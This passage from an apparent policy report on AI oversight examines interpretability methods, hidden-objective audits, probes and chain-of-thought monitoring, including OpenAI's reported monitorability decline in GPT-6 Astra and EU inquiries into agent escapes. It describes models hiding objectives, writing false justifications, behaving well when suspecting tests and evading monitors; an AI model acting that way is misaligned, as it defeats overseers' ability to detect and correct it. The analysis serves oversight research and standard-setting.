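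Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and analysed them by hand. Each took a researcher about a day, and they could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. At that rate, one researcher would need more than four years to explain 1,000 behaviours, and most of what people use language models for is harder than tasks such as closing a quotation mark.

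Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making the network wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed improved both ability and interpretability, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and trained with about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If the multiplier held, a weight-sparse equivalent would need between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than outsiders usually estimate for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

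A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looked for explanations of single weights and found them for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models, but not in a dense model used for comparison. This could reduce the need to start from a hand-written task, though it does not reduce the compute the models require.

### Models that route their output through named concepts

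A concept bottleneck forces a model to represent its input in human concepts before it produces an output. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate wing colour and beak shape, then predict the species from those estimates alone.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the design to classifying and generating text, and reported that its classifiers were as accurate as opaque ones. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these models remain tied to particular tasks and rely on another language model to supply the concepts. More generally, the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed list of concepts discards any information it has no concept for, which may make the model less accurate.

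Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights, is the largest model discussed here that was built to be interpretable. The start-up Guide Labs released it in February 2026, and its developers describe it in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). They first extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged the tags into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a separate model to label more than a trillion tokens of text with those concepts. They then trained Steerling-8B to predict both the missing words in a text and the concepts present in it.

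Just before the output, a concept module divides the model's internal summary of the text, *h*, into three parts. The first, *k*, combines the known concepts. The second, *u*, combines about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training without human labels. The remainder, *ε*, is whatever the other two fail to capture. If *w* is the set of output weights for a possible next word, the score for that word is

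*w*·*h* = *w*·*k* + *w*·*u* + *w*·*ε*.

Because *k* and *u* are sums over concepts, the score is exactly the sum of each concept's contribution plus the remainder, much as points add up on a credit scorecard. Later in training, the developers limited each score to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts.

The division is exact only for the last step. The transformer that decides which concepts are present is as opaque as any other, so a reader can learn that the concept "genetic alteration" raised a word's score but not why the model considered that concept present. The definition by Barbiero and colleagues has the same gap.

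Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026) that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept module. That figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not show how much comes from concepts with human names. Steerling-8B would therefore meet a requirement that 80% of the output pass through a concept module, even if most of its concepts were unreadable. The developers could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder, but decided that this would reduce performance too much.

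Madsen and colleagues also report that overlap between the channel for known concepts and the channel for the rest rose from 1.5 to 2.9 on their measure when they trained the model to follow instructions, and they are unsure why. This is a setback because, if both channels carry the same information, suppressing a known concept in one may leave it active in the other. An assessor would have to test the version that users receive, because an earlier one may be easier to interpret.

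Controlling the model through its concepts works only moderately well. In one test, the developers tried to make the model write about 72 randomly chosen concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept and quality of the text. After the first stage of training, strengthening the concept inside the model gave a combined score of 1.02, compared with 1.16 for describing the concept in the prompt. After further training that included practice in responding to such changes, this method reached 1.15.

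### What the concept module costs

Guide Labs trained small models with and without a concept module, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the module caused a small loss of efficiency that stayed constant as the models grew. If this continues at larger scales, it removes the main commercial objection to such designs. Results from the 8-billion-weight model cannot confirm this, because the published comparison is with other organisations' models, which were trained on different data and mostly with more computation. The table shows average scores in per cent, from the company's own paper.

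| Model | Before instruction training (7 benchmarks) | After instruction training (6 benchmarks) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scores about 10% below the average of the other five models. Afterwards it scores about 26% below, though on different benchmarks. The developers used 2 to 16 times less computation than their competitors and consider the results competitive for that amount of computation.

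Steerling-8B is much further behind frontier models. It scored 46.4% before instruction training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. Steerling-8B's main training run took about 161,000 hours of A100 chip time, which would cost roughly $320,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Its training took about 6.5 × 10²² operations in total. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 150 times as many.

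The effect of a design requirement would therefore depend heavily on its wording. No frontier model could meet a requirement for circuits that a person can check connection by connection. If only a concept module were required, a large developer could probably comply at a tolerable cost, but the assessor would be able to read only the model's last step and not the rest of the network. That would help with tracing topics and tone but offer little protection against a model that has learned to behave differently when it is not being monitored.

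### Examining a finished model

The first obstacle to examining existing models is that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in the space of neuron activations.

For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions 120 degrees apart, each representing one concept. If one concept is active with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, so the active concept is easy to identify. If two are active, they interfere with each other and each measures only 0.5. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and interference is rare because few concepts are active at once.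 But a person who looks at a single neuron sees a mixture of many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a separate network that converts a model's internal values *x* into a much longer list of features *f*, and then uses the features to produce a reconstruction *x̂* of the original values. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*f*ᵢ|.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so only a few features are active for any token. Researchers then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it. In Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

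Changing a feature in this way tests whether it affects the output. Without such a test, a feature's name is weak evidence because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a feature can help reconstruct the model's internal values without being a unit that the model uses.

Circuit tracing connects features to explain how a model produced one output. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's neurons with features whose effects on one another are easy to calculate, and drew the strongest effects as a graph. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the same group prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, and replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to Sacramento. The group found its graphs satisfying for about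 a quarter of the prompts it tried.

Each graph also applies only to its own prompt, and Gao and colleagues note that the method does not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. In another approach, they trained a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to output the other mark. A second experiment had a weaker effect. Both used a model with only four layers, but the researchers suggest building sparse counterparts for narrow subjects such as deception or refusal. These would be more useful to an assessor than a complete explanation of how a model writes code.

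### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is the best-known test of whether examining a model's internals helps an audit. They trained a model to pursue high ratings from the automated graders used in AI training, even where the graders were wrong, and not to reveal this objective. For example, the model had learned that graders supposedly liked recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong.

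Four teams had three days to find a model's objective, which they had not been told. Three of them could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the teams with access to the weights also had the training data, which included documents describing the graders' supposed preferences. An outside auditor of a commercial model might receive one without the other. All four teams also examined the same model, so the result is little evidence of how often auditors would find other objectives.

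In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training examples. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal values fitted to labelled examples, did almost perfectly. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

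The two results are compatible. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only detect what its developer already has in mind. An auditor searching for an unknown objective has no examples to label, but a list of features may help show where to look. A standard could therefore specify probes for known dangers and let auditors choose their tools for unknown ones.

Developers already use evidence from inside their models in system cards, the reports on safety tests that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) examined whether the model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Researchers identified internal representations related to that recognition, suppressed them and repeated the tests. Misbehaviour increased in some cases. An ordinary test could not have shown whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising the test. But Anthropic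 chose the method, carried it out and interpreted the result, so an outsider could not treat it as an independent finding.

### An alarm based on the model's internal values

Probes can also supply an intervention signal. A probe for harmful intent can run while the model processes a prompt, and if its score exceeds a threshold, the system can hold the reply and alert a person. Using the probe doesn't require understanding the rest of the network, and an assessor can test it with labelled prompts.

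A probe on a large service can raise more alarms than people can practically review. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, 1,000 of them dangerous. A probe that catches 95% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would raise about 51,000 alarms a day, of which 950 would be correct. If each took two minutes to review, the provider would need more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts. It would more likely have the system refuse automatically and send only the highest-scoring cases to a person. A clause should therefore set the detection rate, the false alarm rate and what happens to a held reply if nobody reviews it in time.

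### Why nobody can yet prove that a mechanism is absent

If no term in the additive model for credit scoring uses the applicant's age, an assessor can confirm in a minute, by reading the terms, that the model does not use age directly. An assessor of a large language model has no complete list of terms to check in this way.

Sparse autoencoders do not provide a complete inventory of what a model represents. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but that their largest set of features included a feature for only about 60% of them, so the model evidently held the missing information somewhere else. Missing boroughs are easy to detect because the full list is known, but no such list exists for a model's possible motives. Sparse autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the model's activity, and a dangerous mechanism in that part would have no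 feature to identify it.

Testing more inputs does not close the gap. Barbiero and colleagues stress that agreement on a set of samples guarantees nothing about inputs outside it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts are possible. A mechanism that responds only to one rare phrase, such as a password planted in the training data, may stay inactive throughout an audit. A researcher who names features by reading the texts that activate them would then have no texts to work from.

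An assessor could still accept a method that had proved reliable, as doctors accept a blood test that misses a few cases. But measuring a method's reliability requires known answers to compare its results with, and nobody knows which existing models contain hidden objectives. Researchers can plant objectives and count how many an auditor finds. If the auditor finds three out of three, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate exceeds 95% would take 59 successes without a failure. Even then, objectives that arise unintentionally in training may be harder to find than planted ones.

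The higher the auditor's detection rate, the more a clean result lowers the probability that a model contains a dangerous mechanism. Suppose one model in 20 contains such a mechanism and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds 80% of these mechanisms, a clean result lowers the probability from 5% to about 1%. If the auditor finds 20%, the probability falls only to about 4%.

Researchers have also not agreed on what counts as success. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) contrast interpretability with the rest of machine learning, where a new method has to improve results on established benchmarks. Many interpretability studies use small models and single-token predictions, and many lack rigorous comparison with simpler methods. On one benchmark that included this comparison, prompting and further training often steered a model better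 than interpretability methods did. A standards committee could still set a pass mark, but it would have little basis for choosing the number.

### Urgency and modest expectations

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for faster progress. He compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. He expected such a scan in five to ten years but feared that very powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He considered it unacceptable for people not to understand how those systems work. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

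Orgad and colleagues also argue that nobody can, even in principle, fully establish a model's aims without examining its internals, because its behaviour in tests can be consistent with several aims, including passing the tests.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour, is likely to give high confidence that a very capable model is safe. He still considers interpretability valuable as one safeguard among several, with different weaknesses from ordinary tests. Gao and colleagues raise a more pessimistic possibility, that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

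The argument from principle is sound, but it establishes only that internal evidence is necessary for certainty, not that it will be sufficient or arrive in time. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what a standard should require, because even a method that reliably detected most problems would not prove that a model had none. Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts both support a requirement to run internal tests and measure how well they work. The evidence so far favours Nanda's expectations. Probes and audits have produced useful results on particular questions, but complete explanations exist only for very small circuits.

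### One clause that developers could meet and one that they could not

A standard could already contain a clause such as this one for the most capable models:

1. Before release, the provider shall have an independent team audit the exact version it intends to release, with access to its weights, internal values and training data.
2. An assessor shall first test the team on 30 altered copies of the model, of which 20 have a planted objective and 10 do not. The team shall not know how many copies are in each group.
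3. The team shall spend as long on the release version as on each copy, and use the same methods.
4. The provider shall publish the number of planted objectives found, the number of false alarms, the methods used and all findings about the release version.
5. If the team finds an unintended objective, the provider shall not release the model until a different team has repeated the audit.

The numbers are illustrative. Altering a copy takes far less computation than training the original, and the 2025 experiment showed that teams can complete such an audit within days. The audit mainly requires skilled auditors, who are scarce, and tight security. A stolen copy of the weights would be very valuable, so the audit could take place on the provider's premises.

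The clause sets no minimum detection rate because nobody yet knows what rate is achievable. A committee could set one after several years of published results. If the team found 15 of the 20 planted objectives, the true detection rate for objectives of that kind would be at least about 54%, at 95% confidence. The 10 copies without a planted objective measure false alarms, as the correct recommendations do in the test for clinicians. The fifth item is hard to enforce because a provider could retrain the model until the auditors' tools no longer detected the objective. This might only make the objective harder to find, so the second team should be free to use other methods.

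No provider could at present meet the following clause:

> The provider shall prove, by examining the model's weights, that the model contains no mechanism that would cause it to deceive its users or operators.

A requirement that a model contain no deceptive mechanisms would apply to a clearly defined object, since the weights are a specific file. However, researchers have no agreed definition of a deceptive mechanism, and a model that can write a convincing villain needs some representation of deception. Testing a sample of prompts cannot establish that a model has no such mechanisms, and no test method covers the whole network.

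Asking the provider to "explain 99% of the model's computation" would not solve the problem. Developers can report the share of a score that passes through a concept module, or the share of internal activity that an autoencoder reconstructs, but neither measures how much of the computation a person understands. The unexplained 1% could also contain the mechanism the clause was meant to exclude.

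## Keeping the written reasoning of frontier models readable

Nobody can yet read a large language model's aims from its weights, so developers rely heavily on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The most capable models, known as frontier models, usually produce one. A second model, called a monitor, can search this text for signs of misbehaviour and alert a person. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI believes its monitor would probably have caught its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running.

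This safeguard depends on monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's relevant behaviour from its chain of thought or other visible traces. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported signs that their newest models were becoming harder to monitor.

### Why models write out their reasoning

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to try different strategies and correct their mistakes in the reasoning they write before answering.

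A transformer has to write out its reasoning for some tasks because information moves only upwards through its layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each can perform one step of a calculation. The model can complete 100 dependent steps before it writes the next token, but to complete 1,000 it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times. It can answer an easy question without writing any intermediate steps, so the reasoning it writes for one may have little to do with the answer.

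In July 2025, researchers from competing AI companies and from outside the industry published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They acknowledged that such monitoring, like every known method of oversight, lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. They recommended using it alongside other methods, and asked developers to consider how each decision about a model's design and training would affect monitorability.

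### What the text can leave out

In April 2025, Anthropic tested whether models disclose what influenced their answers. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. They selected the cases in which the hint had changed the answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. Instead of mentioning the hint, the models often invented false arguments for those answers, which are justifications rather than rationales in the terms of the ISO/IEC draft on explainability.

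The low rates may exaggerate the problem. Exame also reports work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the text never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures.

Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and each needs a different test:

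- The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons for it. Hints like Anthropic's can reveal this.
- The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, but the words do not describe that computation. Testers can alter or shorten the text and check whether the answer gets worse.
- The exact wording carries hidden content. Testers can reword the text without changing its apparent meaning and check whether performance falls.

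A model's chain of thought may omit what a monitor needs even when the model cannot do the task without it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) replace the division between necessary and unnecessary reasoning with four levels of necessity. Using hard and realistic prediction tasks, they found monitoring failures at all three levels they tested. For example, a model may have to write out a calculation but not its reason for choosing that calculation.

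Faithfulness and monitorability are therefore different properties, and *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that each needs its own evidence. A model might give a false reason for deleting a file but still write that it is about to delete it, which is enough for a monitor protecting the file. A standard on intervention signals should test for monitorability, and a standard on explanations should test for faithfulness.

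### How OpenAI measures monitorability

The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) follow a method that the company's researchers published in 2025. One model performs a task, and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. The researchers know the correct answer, so they can score the monitor. The question may concern whether a planted hint influenced the result, which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether the result has a certain property, such as containing code that cheats its tests.

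Each test uses three kinds of monitor. One reads the task and the chain of thought, another reads the task, the model's actions and its final output, and the third reads everything. Comparing their results shows how much the reasoning text helps a monitor.

OpenAI summarises the results with a metric called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate.

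The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores about 0.25. The metric therefore avoids the problem with AESIA's forced-error test, in which an overseer could catch every error by rejecting everything.

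A monitor can score well and still raise too many alarms to be practical. One that catches 95% of misbehaviour and correctly passes 95% of acceptable behaviour scores about 0.90, but if misbehaviour is rare, most of its alarms will be false, as with the probe for dangerous prompts. A standard would need to set the two rates separately and state how common the misbehaviour is in practice.

In OpenAI's tests, scores generally rise as the chain of thought gets longer, and monitors given the reasoning do substantially better than those given only the actions. Some kinds of misbehaviour can't be identified from actions alone. For example, if a model does badly on a safety test, its answers may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed deliberately.

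### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", mainly its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

Most of the decline came from shorter text. Astra more often wrote an almost empty chain of thought, and it scored lower in almost every test at medium reasoning effort. The gap mostly closed at longer lengths, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, the researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. But Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. Across all the tests, Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor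 could see only actions and final outputs, but lower at most lengths when the monitor could also see the reasoning.

Astra could also do far more with its reasoning switched off. The system card relates this to tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which suggest that the tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by how long they take people.

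A third change concerns controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Testers give the model a problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, and measure how often it follows the rule. Low scores are reassuring because they suggest that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to, though apparently not on tasks that it could complete only by reasoning in text.

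Other developers reported smaller changes. Davies and Bearman note that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning remained legible and informative. Anthropic found slightly greater controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Claude Mythos Preview.

### Whether better behaviour makes up for it

OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

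This evidence is relevant but not independent of the problem. The flags come from a monitor, so some of the drop could reflect cases it missed. Missed cases could explain the whole difference only if the monitor's detection rate for Astra were less than half its rate for Sol. That seems unlikely, but a smaller effect is quite plausible.

Good behaviour in tests is also weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, and developers learn of such suspicions mostly from the chain of thought. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment. If later models stop writing down such suspicions, testers could miss that a model behaved well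 only because it suspected a test.

OpenAI accepts much of this. It expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over from training to other situations.

### Why monitorability declines

The best-known cause is training pressure on the text itself. If a grader penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that Astra's training involved no significant direct pressure of this kind, but controllability still rose, especially during reinforcement learning.

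In November OpenAI published a wider study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). It examined two indirect signs of monitorability: controllability and ability without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and so does lower perplexity after initial training, which means the model predicts text better. The researchers call both signs imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

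This conclusion is troubling because better prediction of text is a basic aim of training. In the LessWrong forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) reaches a similar view and asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to ability without a chain of thought. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the same study also found, somewhat reassuringly, that models with greater control over their reasoning were not always better at avoiding monitors.

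*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards can also make a model unmonitorable, and it presents early work on a remedy. It also lists causes that others have identified, such as graders that receive the chain of thought by accident. Even a grader that sees only the answer may affect the reasoning, because the same model writes both.

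### Questions from the European Commission

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for digital policy, said the Commission had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. She said the questions covered the number and kind of incidents, the models involved and the companies' responses. In August the Commission had already asked all the leading AI companies how they monitor their models once they are on the market.

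On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings over the incidents to begin in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its yearly sales.

These questions give the Commission information but do not specify how monitorable a model has to be. Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the Act. Uuk reports that several civil society groups and two members of the European Parliament have called for full enforcement of both the Act and the Code. In their open letter, they object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity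 to check those declarations. The possible requirements below have the same problem.

### No training pressure on the reasoning text

A standard could prohibit graders from using the chain of thought during training. An assessor would inspect what each grader receives. The assessor could also insert a harmless marker word into a sample of chains of thought and check that it never appears in the graders' inputs.

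The rule would take little computation to follow, but developers would lose a way to improve the text. Chains of thought can contain dangerous or offensive material, and a developer that cannot train this out has to filter the text before users see it. The rule would also block some potentially useful research. OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without teaching models to hide things, and these methods might need to reward the reasoning directly. A standard could allow an exception for a method that has improved monitorability in independent tests.

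The strongest objection to the rule is that Astra would probably have passed, if OpenAI's account is correct, even though its monitorability fell substantially. The rule removes one known cause of decline and leaves the others. It is still worth having because it takes little effort to follow and an assessor can check it, provided that nobody treats compliance as evidence that a model is monitorable.

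### A published monitorability score

Davies and Bearman propose that developers disclose five things about each major model:

1. whether qualified outsiders can read the raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of the architecture;
2. how easily a person can follow the text, on a scale from 0 to 4;
3. results from a set of faithfulness tests that covers all three failures described above;
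4. the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss;
5. how much the chain of thought improves monitoring over actions alone.

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of this information, but none had published all of it. At least one developer had reported each item, so reporting all of them should be manageable. However, the companies' figures are hard to compare because their tests and definitions differ. A standard could make the figures comparable by specifying the tasks, the monitor and the length of the reasoning. The monitor matters because a more capable one may raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed.

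The fifth item is important because a developer that reported only the legibility of the text would miss cases where access to the reasoning makes a monitor overlook more violations. Exame reports an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it received only the record of actions and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI published neither the number of cases nor an explanation, so the result needs repeating. Plausible reasoning may have led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless, much as a visible formula seemed to distract people from an overpriced apartment.

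An outsider can check a published score only with access to the raw text, and commercial access varies. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that Anthropic offered raw, summarised or hidden reasoning, that OpenAI offered only summaries, and that Google's programming interface returned only a cryptographic signature. Developers have good reason to be cautious, because competitors could train their own models on the text. Davies and Bearman would therefore give access only to qualified evaluators. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already received raw chains of thought from several developers under agreed terms.

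Conditions on access can also weaken an evaluation. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process Astra's full reasoning, and AISI said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Models from the same family may miss the same problems, so a standard should let the assessor choose which model monitors the reasoning.

Publication alone may not change much. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, attracted criticism and released the model. Davies and Bearman conclude that pressure on a company's reputation may not be enough, but their proposal would at least reveal a decline before it caused an accident.

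### A minimum score

Setting a minimum score would give the measurement a consequence. For example, a standard could bar a provider from releasing a model unless a monitor that reads everything scores at least 0.7 on a fixed set of tests.

The clause would have to specify the reasoning effort used in testing, because Astra scores much better when it writes more. Otherwise, a provider could run the tests at the highest setting and sell the model at a lower one. The safest rule is to test every setting that users can choose and count the worst result.

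The sample also has to be large. Suppose a test includes 100 cases of misbehaviour and 100 harmless ones, and the monitor catches 85% of the misbehaviour and clears 90% of the harmless cases. The score is about 0.77, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.85, so the assessor could not be confident that the true score exceeds 0.7. With four times as many cases and the same score, the interval would be half as wide and its lower end would be above 0.7. Realistic cases of misbehaviour take a lot of work to construct, and OpenAI already leaves out results with too few of them.

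Compliance would require more computing power. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a fairly small model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one that wrote less. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computation for each answer. A company that handles millions of requests would therefore have higher costs and slower replies.

Nobody knows which number would be safe, however. Assessors cannot tell from a laboratory score of 0.7 how often a monitor would miss a rare and serious case in use, particularly if the model knew about the monitor. A minimum for the chain of thought alone could also fail a model whose actions are easy to monitor, and could tempt developers to train the text directly, which the first rule forbids. The minimum should therefore apply to the whole monitoring system, including any checks on actions or on the model's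 internal values. Until there is enough data to choose a common number, a standard could require each provider to publish its own limit before training begins and to hold back a model that falls below it. An assessor could then check whether OpenAI had kept its promise not to accept a decline beyond a limit.

### A ban on architectures that reason without text

Developers have a strong incentive to bypass text because it limits how much information a model can pass from one step of reasoning to the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 10,000 internal numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold up to 160,000 bits. Researchers have built models that pass such lists between steps without writing text. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a frontier model doing this.

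Less radical designs can also let a model do more of its reasoning outside the text. A looped transformer sends information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. If the 100-layer model in the earlier example looped four times, it could complete 400 steps between tokens, and a 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through the text only twice. Press reports have described Astra as a looped transformer, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this. OpenAI is "quite confident" that differences in architecture do not explain the rise in controllability, but that statement does not address whether they explain Astra's greater ability without a chain of thought.

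Every transformer does some reasoning without text, so a workable ban on such reasoning would need a limit, such as a maximum number of consecutive layers between written tokens. An assessor could check this from the design documents and the running code. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share architectural details with outside evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk, but warned that such details could easily leak. The larger drawback is that developers subject to the ban would lose any gain in speed or ability that the prohibited designs offer, while developers outside the law's reach could still use them.

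Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in capability cannot come at the expense of scrutability, which is the principle behind such a ban. But a limit on layers would not protect scrutability, because ordinary models also reason better without text as their perplexity falls. A provider could obey the limit and still produce a model that seldom needs to write out its reasoning.

A regulator could instead limit what a model can do with its written reasoning switched off. Testers would give it longer and longer tasks and record where it begins to fail. The limit would apply to every architecture, including future ones, and AISI's tests suggest that this can be measured. But it would also restrict general ability, since better models tend to need less written reasoning for the same task. Legislators would have to decide whether to accept that restriction, and a standards committee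 could then write the test.

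## Automated driving and the timed request to take over

The most precise existing rule on an intervention signal is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems in cars. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways for long periods without help from the driver. When such a system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", a request that the driver take back control, and stop the car itself if the driver doesn't respond. The regulation specifies, in seconds, when the warning must escalate and how long the driver has to respond. A clause under the heading "Reaction timeframe" in the draft European oversight standard would need the same kind of detail.

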